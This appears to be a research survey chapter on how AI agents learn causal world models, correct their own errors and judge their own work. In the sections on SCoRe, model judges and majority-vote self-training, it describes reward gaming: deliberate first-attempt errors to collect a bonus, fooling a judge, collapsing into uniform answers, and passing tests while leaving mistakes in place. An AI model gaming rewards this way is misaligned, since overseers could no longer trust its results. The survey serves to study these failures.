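Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers and has the logs of 200 outages. Staff restarted the server in half of them. It recovered within ten minutes in 74 of those 100 cases, but in only 26 of the other 100. To forecast whether a server that staff have just restarted will recover, 74% is the right figure. To decide whether to restart the next one, the agent needs to know why the outages happened. Say half were traffic surges, which usually pass by themselves, and half were full disks, which usually don't:

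| Cause of outage | Recovered after a restart | Recovered without a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic surge | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Full disk | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All outages | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

Restarting makes no difference to either kind of outage. It only looks effective because staff tended to restart servers during surges.

An intervention forces a variable to take a value, whatever would normally have determined it. Researchers write this as do(restart). If f is the cause of the outage, then:

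P(recovery | do(restart)) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(f) × P(recovery | restart, f) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The chance of recovery without a restart is also 0.5. The calculation works only if f covers everything that influences both the decision to restart and the recovery. A causal model extends this calculation to a whole system by specifying which variables directly affect which others, and how strongly. One can then work out the result of any intervention.

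If the logs of staff restarting servers omit the cause of each outage, more logs won't help an agent learn what a restart does, but restarting servers at random would. An agent that imitates the staff may be copying decisions that depended on things it can't see. Reinforcement learning provides evidence somewhat like that from random restarts, because the agent chooses its own commands using only what is in its context and then sees the results.

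### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that some agents must have learned a causal model. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent makes a decision that doesn't affect the other things its reward depends on, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
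- The environment can change in a very wide range of ways, including random mixtures of changes. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no retraining.
- After every such change, the agent's expected reward is within a small amount δ, called its regret, of the best possible.

In almost all environments that meet these conditions, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the reward. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model may omit weak causal links.

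The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose one decision is better by x after change A, and another is better by y after change B. If A happens with probability p and B otherwise, the best decision switches when px = (1 − p)y. A switch at p = 0.25 therefore means x is three times y. Enough of these comparisons determine the whole causal model.

The first condition excludes most of what AI agents do. For example, the theorem doesn't cover restarting a server, because the restart is meant to change whether the server works. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such actions.

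### Reaching many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions change the environment. People use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). In Richens and colleagues' theorem, it means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

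The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random. It can pursue any goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most:

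|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose a command works 70% of the time. The agent's first action commits it to one of two bets: that at most k of the next 100 tries will work, or that more than k will. A competent agent bets on "more" when k is 40 and "at most" when k is 90. Its choice switches when k is near 70, which reveals the command's probability of working. If δ is 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.22 for goals of up to 11 subgoals and to 0.07 for goals of up to 101.

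If every goal must be reached in one step, even a perfect agent's choices give no information about these probabilities. The agent can also lack information about rare events. For example, if a command wipes a disk once in 1,000 uses, the error limit at 101 subgoals is about 0.005, five times the true probability.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. The method needs agents that pursue a variety of goals. A fixed rule for pursuing one goal only picks one of five actions in each of 20 states, which gives at most about 46 bits of information, far too little to determine 2,000 transition probabilities.

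Reaching new goals also takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. Suppose a server's memory use and response time always rise together. To reach its goals, an agent needs to know what each command does to both. It doesn't need to know whether one causes the other unless someone might change the memory use directly.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems assume an agent that already performs well, so neither shows that training on rewards will produce one. Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't make a simple reward sufficient for learning it. If several causal models fit the training data equally well, as with the server logs without causes, no training method can pick out the right one from those data alone. The 2025 theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, only that its behaviour contains the information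 in the model.

The assumption of broad competence has drawn the most direct criticism. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single limit on an agent's failure rate can hold for goals of every length if the agent ignores its history and is less than optimal. For example, an agent that is 1% worse than the best agent at one subgoal would have less than 1% of the best agent's chance of achieving a goal that required that subgoal 500 times. This result is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum goal length, but it shows that the assumption is harder to satisfy for long goals.

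Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For the unreliable command, with up to 101 subgoals and δ at 0.1, their error limit is 0.03 rather than 0.07. However, their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of transitions whose probabilities are already known.

Other assumptions matter less. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and don't see the whole state. The result in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of test goals. Nayebi also shows that when part of the state is hidden, the agent's memory must distinguish histories that lead to different outcomes, but its behaviour may not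 reveal the hidden mechanism. Even a perfect model of what each action does is not generally enough to answer a counterfactual question, such as whether a server that recovered after a restart would have recovered anyway.

The assumption that every state can be reached from every other fits real work badly, because some actions are irreversible. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't get it back. Overall, the theorems make it likely that an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long tasks has learned a good deal about what its actions do. They support much weaker conclusions about an agent that is strong in some areas and weak in others.

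### Training on predictions

Zhipu's reinforcement learning gives agents no direct practice at predicting tool output. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that do. Meta mid-trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (2025) on 5 trillion tokens, including records of running programs and of commands run in isolated machines. The model learned to predict a program's output and whether the program finishes. These records are good for learning cause and effect because a program's result depends mostly on its code and inputs, which are available to the model.

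*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) had agents try alternatives to an expert's actions and learn to predict what happened, in addition to imitating the expert. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, this raised success from 64.1% to 70.3%. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) repeated the comparison, but success rose only from 77.6% to 78.1%.

The researchers' own method, RWML, rewards a model for correctly predicting what it will observe after an action. The model first attempts tasks, and the researchers split the record of these attempts into single steps. For each step, the model gets the history and the action, reasons about the result, and writes what it expects to observe next. A separate model measures how close the prediction is in meaning to the real observation. The reward is 1 if they are close enough and 0 otherwise, and the researchers use GRPO to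 train the model on this reward. They used a model with 7 billion parameters for ALFWorld and one with 8 billion for the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Fine-tuning on next observations | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Reward for predictions (RWML) | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reward for task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
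| Fine-tuning on next observations, then task reward | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Practice at prediction made the models better at acting, even without a reward for finishing tasks. On τ²-Bench, it helped about as much as rewarding success. The control with a reward for format shows that exposure to the environment alone wasn't enough. Fine-tuning on the same observations made the agents worse, perhaps because it trained them to write observations without reasoning first. It also lowered the smaller model's score on a test of general knowledge by ten points, compared with about two for RWML.

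It is less clear that the models learned causes. In one of the researchers' examples, the trained agent finds a knife quickly because it expects knives to be on countertops. That expectation reflects a correlation, since walking to the countertop doesn't put a knife there. The drop in the share of invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench, from 24.9% to 8.8%, looks more causal, because the agents had a better idea of which calls would work. The benefit also depended on the starting model. The 7-billion-parameter model struggled to turn better predictions into better decisions on τ²-Bench.

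The choice of reward matters a great deal. When a language model judged the predictions instead and could give partial credit, success on ALFWorld fell to 3.6%, and the judge sometimes rewarded attempts to game it. A nearly correct prediction can also be useless. Li and colleagues describe predicted WebShop pages that closely match the real page but leave out the product the agent is looking for. A method called BehR therefore shows a fixed agent both the predicted page and the real one, and rewards the prediction if the agent is about equally likely to take the recorded next action in both cases.

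*Role-Agent* (2026) has the agent predict several steps ahead during the task and adds the accuracy of those predictions to the reward. This keeps the predictions relevant to the agent's current behaviour, but it could encourage the agent to choose actions with predictable results, such as rereading a file. RWML avoids this problem because the actions are already fixed when the model predicts their results.

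### Accurate predictions without the rule

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learns to predict accurately also learns the underlying rule. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions well. They then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data to predict the force on a planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravity. But its force predictions were badly wrong, and the formulas that best fitted them were not Newton's law and differed from one set of solar systems to another.

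An orbit is a regular curve, so a model can continue it without representing any force. The model also saw only undisturbed orbits, never what happens when something pushes a planet. The result is therefore strong evidence against expecting models to learn causal rules from passive prediction, but weaker evidence about agents that see the effects of their own actions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that the training set-up was partly responsible for the result. Its transformers did learn to represent forces after changes that included limiting their input to the most recent positions.

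There is also evidence that predictors can learn more than surface patterns. Richens and Everitt cite a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in the training data. When Men and colleagues had small models write out what each action would produce, the models planned much better.

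### Changing the rules

Changing the rules can show whether an agent knows what its actions do or has only memorised what worked. Vafa and colleagues used a similar idea in 2024 with a model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The model gave valid directions almost every time, but often failed when the researchers forced it to take detours.

One could test an agent's causal model in ALFWorld by making the fridge heat things and the microwave cool them. An agent with a good causal model should then heat a cold mug in the fridge, but still look for mugs in the same places. A control version that changes only the names of the appliances would show how much of any drop in success comes from unfamiliar wording. Asking the agent to predict the result of each action before taking it would help distinguish a wrong model from a bad plan.

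It also matters whether the agent knows about the change. If the prompt explains the new rule, the test measures whether the agent can work out the consequences, as in the 2024 theorem. Otherwise, the agent has to notice the change and work out the new rule, which is harder. One or two changes may be too few, since an agent could learn a special response to each. AutoEnv, a system in Li and colleagues' survey, generates environments with many different rules. As the environments became more varied, the best fixed strategy fell further behind what an agent could achieve by adapting to each one.

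An evaluator could use the server example to test whether an agent looks for causes. The evaluator would simulate two companies whose logs contain the same recovery rates, 74% with a restart and 26% without, but not the reason for each outage. At the first company restarts have no effect, and at the second they cause the whole difference. The agent can't tell the companies apart from the logs, but it could restart the server in a random half of the next 40 outages. It should then see about ten recoveries in each group of 20 at the first company, and about 15 with a restart and five without at the second.

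## Correcting mistakes during a task

When an action has an effect the agent didn't predict, the agent has to notice and repair the damage. Outside feedback can help. If the calendar agent's fix breaks repeating events, a failed test shows that something is wrong, and often where. But if the agent changes the wrong settings file and no test covers it, every command appears to succeed, and the agent can find the mistake only by reviewing its own work. Researchers call correction without outside feedback intrinsic self-correction.

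### Asking a model to check its answer

By 2023, several groups had reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. The models therefore revised only wrong answers and could never spoil a right one. Without that help, two rounds of review lowered accuracy:

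| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The models couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning, and asking them to review it may have suggested that something was wrong. The wording of the request also affected accuracy. After one review, Llama-2's accuracy in mathematics fell from 62% to 43.5% with one prompt, but only to 58% with another.

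Those models are long out of date. Labs have since trained reasoning models, which often question and revise their work before answering. But needless revision hasn't disappeared. *PIVOT* (2026) examines an earlier method in which a critic reviews an agent's travel plans. With Claude 4.6 Opus, the critic made 95 corrections where none was needed, and 40 of them made the result worse. The share of justified objections fell from 99% to 49% as the underlying model got stronger, probably because stronger models make fewer mistakes.

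The mistakes that remain may also be harder to fix. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison in which the weakest of three models corrected 26.8% of its errors and the strongest corrected 16.7%. The strongest model presumably failed on harder problems, so the comparison doesn't show that it was worse at correcting the same errors.

### Why simple training fails

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train models directly to correct their own mistakes in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each mathematics problem. Between attempts, they told the model that its solution might contain an error, but not whether it did. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

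The researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own wrong answers, each paired with a correct one. This raised second-attempt accuracy to 54.2%, only 1.8 points above the first attempt. They then added pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes. The resulting model scored 55.0% on both attempts, and its second attempt never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

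Another problem with fine-tuning was that the examples contained mistakes the model had made before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. The model got better at fixing its old mistakes but worse at fixing its new ones. Kumar and colleagues call this distribution shift.

Reinforcement learning avoids that problem because the model practises on its current mistakes. But when the researchers rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved and the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can earn as much reward by giving its best answer first and repeating it as by learning to correct mistakes.

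### Rewarding improvement between attempts

The researchers' own method, SCoRe, makes repetition less attractive by training in two stages:

1. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises the first for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The first attempt therefore keeps most of its old mistakes, and the model has to earn more by fixing them.
2. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward:

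b = α(r<sub>2</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>)

Here r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the totals are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

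Under these totals, a model could game the bonus by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then fixing it, which earns 3, while being right twice earns 2. SCoRe guards against this by using the bonus to train only the second attempt, so the model gains nothing from a deliberate error in the first. Since the first answer has already been given, the bonus in effect makes the second result count 1 + α times as much.

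The guard seems to have worked, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. The risk would be greater if a lab added such a bonus to a single reward for a whole agent attempt, because an agent could break a test and repair it to collect the bonus.

After training with SCoRe, a model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Before training, accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts, so the change between attempts improved by 15.6 points. Of those, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

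The evidence of real repair is better in programming, where the researchers trained a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. On HumanEval, a set of tasks outside the training data, the trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second. It corrected a wrong first answer on 15.2% of all the problems, up from 7.9% before training.

In mathematics, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. Each difference is only about ten problems, so the evidence for each part individually is weak. SCoRe trained models for only one round of revision, on problems much shorter than most agent tasks.

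### Learning from examples that contain mistakes

Zhipu uses a different method when it fine-tunes *GLM-5* on agent trajectories. Suppose an example shows a coding agent editing the wrong file, seeing a test fail, undoing the edit and fixing the right file. Cutting out the mistake would also remove the reason for the repair. But training on the whole example would teach the model to edit the wrong file first. Zhipu keeps the mistake in the text and masks it out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. One way to write this is:

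L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> m<sub>t</sub> log π(y<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>)

The mask m<sub>t</sub> is 0 for tokens in the faulty segment and 1 for the other tokens the model learns to write. The wrong edit stays in the history h<sub>t</sub>, so the model learns to undo it without learning to make it.

Masking requires reliably marking where a mistake begins and ends. It also doesn't prevent distribution shift, because the mistakes in the examples may differ from the ones the trained model makes. GLM-5 later practices on its own mistakes during reinforcement learning, so its final scores don't show how much the masking contributed.

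### Errors in the model's own text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct errors because they lack the knowledge. The test places the same error, such as "the answer of 1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the part of the reply that the model has supposedly already written. The "blind spot" is:

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

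If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, is 65%. The average for 14 open-weight models without reasoning was close to that, at 64.5%. These models were often able to fix an error but didn't do so when it was in their own text.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors. Qwen3-32B can run with or without reasoning. When its own text contained an error, it reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without reasoning and 89.4% with it.

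Training data seems to explain much of the difference. Words such as "wait" and "however" are rare in ordinary fine-tuning examples but common in text from reasoning models. Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, mostly outside mathematics, and its blind spot shrank by 76%, even though the test problems were largely mathematical. Without any training, adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. All these replies contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, as reviewing did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

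The 64.5% figure also doesn't measure how often models miss the mistakes they make naturally. When Tsui presented real model errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to find the rest.

### Recovering from planted faults

Agents usually have more information than a model reviewing an answer, because the environment responds to their actions. Researchers test how agents use this feedback by making a tool fail or return false information partway through a task.

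*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents with 12 types of planted fault, such as timeouts and week-old data. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures came from agents confidently using wrong tool output, not from crashes. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) planted tool errors in software project tasks and found that the stronger models, Sol and Claude, already completed the recoverable cases.

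Other faults caused more trouble. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026), planted faults cut average scores from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 for agents built on two open-weight models. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its score than the 20-billion-parameter one. Many of these faults were permanent, so some of the loss may have been unavoidable. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) simulated faults that corrupt the model's own output. Agents recovered from 3.3% to 25.9% of the resulting malformed tool calls, depending on the model.

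Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, successful and failed attempts received error signals at similar rates. But before recovery became impossible, the agent had responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful attempts, compared with 37% of the failed ones. This correlation doesn't show that responding caused the success, since easier tasks may also produce errors that are easier to understand.

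### Recovering from silent mistakes

An agent's mistakes often produce no error message. If an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, for example, the tool still reports success. For *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 such mistakes from real attempts at customer-service and other tool-using tasks. They restored the environment to just after each mistake and had 12 models continue from there, with varying amounts of help. To recover fully, an agent had to correct the mistake, finish the task, leave other data intact and, if there was a user, tell them about the mistake.

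| Help given | All models: corrected | All models: fully recovered | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Told that an action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Told which action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Given repair guidance | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

These rates include 15 mistakes that were impossible to fix and 57 for which the researchers knew of no fix. Among the customer-service and scripted tool-use tasks with a known fix, the best model fully recovered in 54% of cases when it had repair guidance. Most models were also continuing from another model's history, so the test only partly measures how well models fix their own mistakes.

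An agent can pass a task's tests without fixing its earlier mistakes. In AppWorld's simulated phone apps, 40 of the 84 passing attempts left the original mistake in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. Training with a grader that misses such mistakes doesn't reward the agent for fixing them.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, tested agents on their own mistakes in long desktop tasks. They took 619 failed attempts by six models, found the decisive error in each, and restarted the agent 0 to 25 steps after that error.

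| Agent | No help | Told that an error exists | Told where it is and what kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |

These rates probably understate how often agents recover from mistakes in general, because every case came from a failed attempt. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks when it started from the beginning.

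Learning where the error was helped these agents more than it helped most models in Dokme and colleagues' test, perhaps because these agents were stronger models and also learned what kind of error it was. When a mistake had spread from one application to another, agents without this help returned to the original application in only 33% of cases and otherwise patched the later output. When told the location, they returned in 93% of cases, but only about one in ten of those attempts succeeded.

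Recovery also became less likely as more steps passed after the error. Agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, and none recovered when they restarted 25 steps after the error. But the three strongest models had fewer than 20 such cases between them, so their exact recovery rate is uncertain.

### Training agents to recover

Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 successful recoveries. As in Zhipu's method, the mistakes stayed in the history, but the model learned to write only the recovery. To collect the examples, the researchers gave hints about the error, then removed the hints before training.

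| Training | Recovery from its own failed attempts | Success from a fresh start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 9.2% |
| Successful attempts only | 0.35% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 10.3% | 24.5% |

The second and third versions trained on the same number of tokens, so the improvement in recovery came from the kind of example, not from extra training. This comparison is stronger evidence for learning from masked mistakes than GLM-5's overall scores, and it shows that supervised fine-tuning can teach some recovery. The agent could check the screen for signs of trouble, whereas Kumar and colleagues' model could examine only its own answer. The trained agent still never recovered in cases that began 20 or more steps after the error.

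Rewards for finishing tasks can also make agents respond better to visible errors. For example, Apple's agent learned to keep trying after failed calls. But this doesn't show that the agent got better at finding mistakes that don't make a call fail.

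## Judging one's own work

An agent has to suspect that its work is wrong before it can repair a mistake that no test catches. When the calendar agent thinks it has finished, it has to judge whether its patch is correct and how sure it can be. It also has to check that the whole job is done and tell the user about anything it skipped. A reward for passing the tests doesn't directly score any of these judgements.

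### Marking proofs

Judging a piece of work can be easier than producing it, partly because the judge sees how it turned out. JEV was a poor household agent but a useful judge of finished attempts. Liu and colleagues found that it had the knowledge to act well. In situations such as standing at the table with a mug that still needed heating, it gave the required step a probability of only 14.6%. This rose to 77.6% when the researchers deleted the table from the goal, so JEV had been favoring the easier step of putting the mug down. When acting as judges, all six models tested gave the required step more credit once they were shown what it led to.

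An agent reviewing its own finished work has the same advantage, but it may not use it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, studied this problem with mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which have no final number to compare and no tests to run. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained better judgement into the model in three steps, all with GRPO:

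1. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict the score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s the experts'.
2. A verifier could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the faults. Experts therefore marked some of the verifier's analyses too, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to do the same. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark.
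3. The model that writes proofs, the prover, learned to add an assessment of its own work, which the verifier and meta-verifier checked.

With the second step, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

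If the prover's output has the right format, its reward is:

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's mark for the written assessment. If m is 1, the totals are:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward for the proof | Reward for the assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
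| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a proof has failed, the prover gets a higher reward for admitting it than for falsely claiming success. A correct proof gets a much higher reward than either, so the prover gains nothing by failing on purpose. Its best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as it can before it submits.

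The trained prover seems able to identify its better proofs. On shortlisted problems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it made 32 separate attempts at each problem and could revise its proof up to seven times per attempt. The proofs it rated highest got clearly better marks than the average proof. However, those marks came from the verifier whose judgement had been used to train the prover.

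The model's contest results are better evidence because human experts marked them. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. The scores reflect a search that took a great deal of computing, as well as the training. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 assessments of each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

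Experts were needed less as training went on. In the last two rounds, the verifier labelled new proofs automatically by writing many analyses of each one. A proof counted as correct if no analysis found a fault that the meta-verifier confirmed. Quality checks showed that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but a flawed proof would have gone into the training data as correct if every analysis missed the fault.

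DeepSeek later applied the idea to work with no definite right answer. In *DeepSeek-V4*, one network is both actor and judge, so its reasoning ability can improve its judgments. But the judge probably shares the actor's blind spots. If the model doesn't know that 1900 wasn't a leap year, it will write incorrect date code and then approve it. The judge's training also includes human annotations, which provide an outside standard.

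### When a model rewards its own verdicts

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without using correct answers to grade its solutions. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

The method relies on the most common answer usually being right. Suppose the problem is to count the leap years from 1896 to 1912. Of 32 solutions, 20 wrongly include 1900 and answer five, and 12 correctly answer four. Solutions that match the majority get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 0.625. Each wrong solution then has an advantage of +0.375, and each correct one has −0.625. The update makes the mistake more common, so the next vote will favor it more.

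On two of the three training sets, the method roughly doubled the model's best accuracy on separate contest problems, about the same result as training on correct answers. On the third and hardest set, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree.

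Later work has found the same pattern in other models. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that answered "0" to both a chemistry question about sugar and a physics question about a wheel, even though its reasoning had reached the correct answer each time. So the model could still solve the problems, but had learned to give final answers that didn't follow from its solutions.

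Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at its peak, which they could find by holding out just 1% of the problems with their correct answers.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable, with about the same accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, where the majority is more often right. The model kept improving over three passes through the data and did about as well as a model trained with correct answers to all the problems.

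The first two remedies use a standard that the model can't change as it learns. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead rewards a model for giving the same answer to different wordings of a question. Accuracy stayed stable in three models for which it fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. In principle, a model could still answer "0" to every wording, so the method makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

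Researchers still disagree about when training without correct answers works, according to the review of earlier work in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). Some of the gains may have come from test problems in the model's earlier training data, or from effects that even meaningless rewards can produce.

Majority voting also suits mathematics better than agent work. Two correct patches for the calendar program will rarely be identical, so a lab would need a model to judge them. The same drift could then happen more subtly, as the agent learns what the judge approves and the judge becomes more likely to approve the agent's work. The researchers noticed the collapse in mathematics easily because they had correct answers to test against. A lab with no way to grade the work except a model judge might not notice the drift for some time.

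### Rewarding honest confidence

DeepSeek's score of 0.5 means that a proof has minor errors, not that the prover is 50% sure of it. The reward wouldn't teach the prover to express such doubts. It is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the score the prover claims and s is the score the proof gets. If the prover thinks its proof has a 70% chance of scoring 1 and a 30% chance of scoring 0, it does best to claim 1, which earns 0.7 on average, compared with 0.58 for claiming 0.7.

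Ordinary rewards for correct answers have a similar weakness. A wild guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q after each answer, as a number from 0 to 1. They changed the reward to:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions such as the chance of rain. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is:

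p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability. If its answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 50% or 90% earns 0.45, and stating 100% earns 0.40. A model that states the true probability earns p² on average, which is higher for likelier answers, so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right.

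The reward needs both parts. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities when used by itself, but its penalties have no limit. If it replaced the Brier score here, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

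The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often couldn't be sure of its answer. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

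| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

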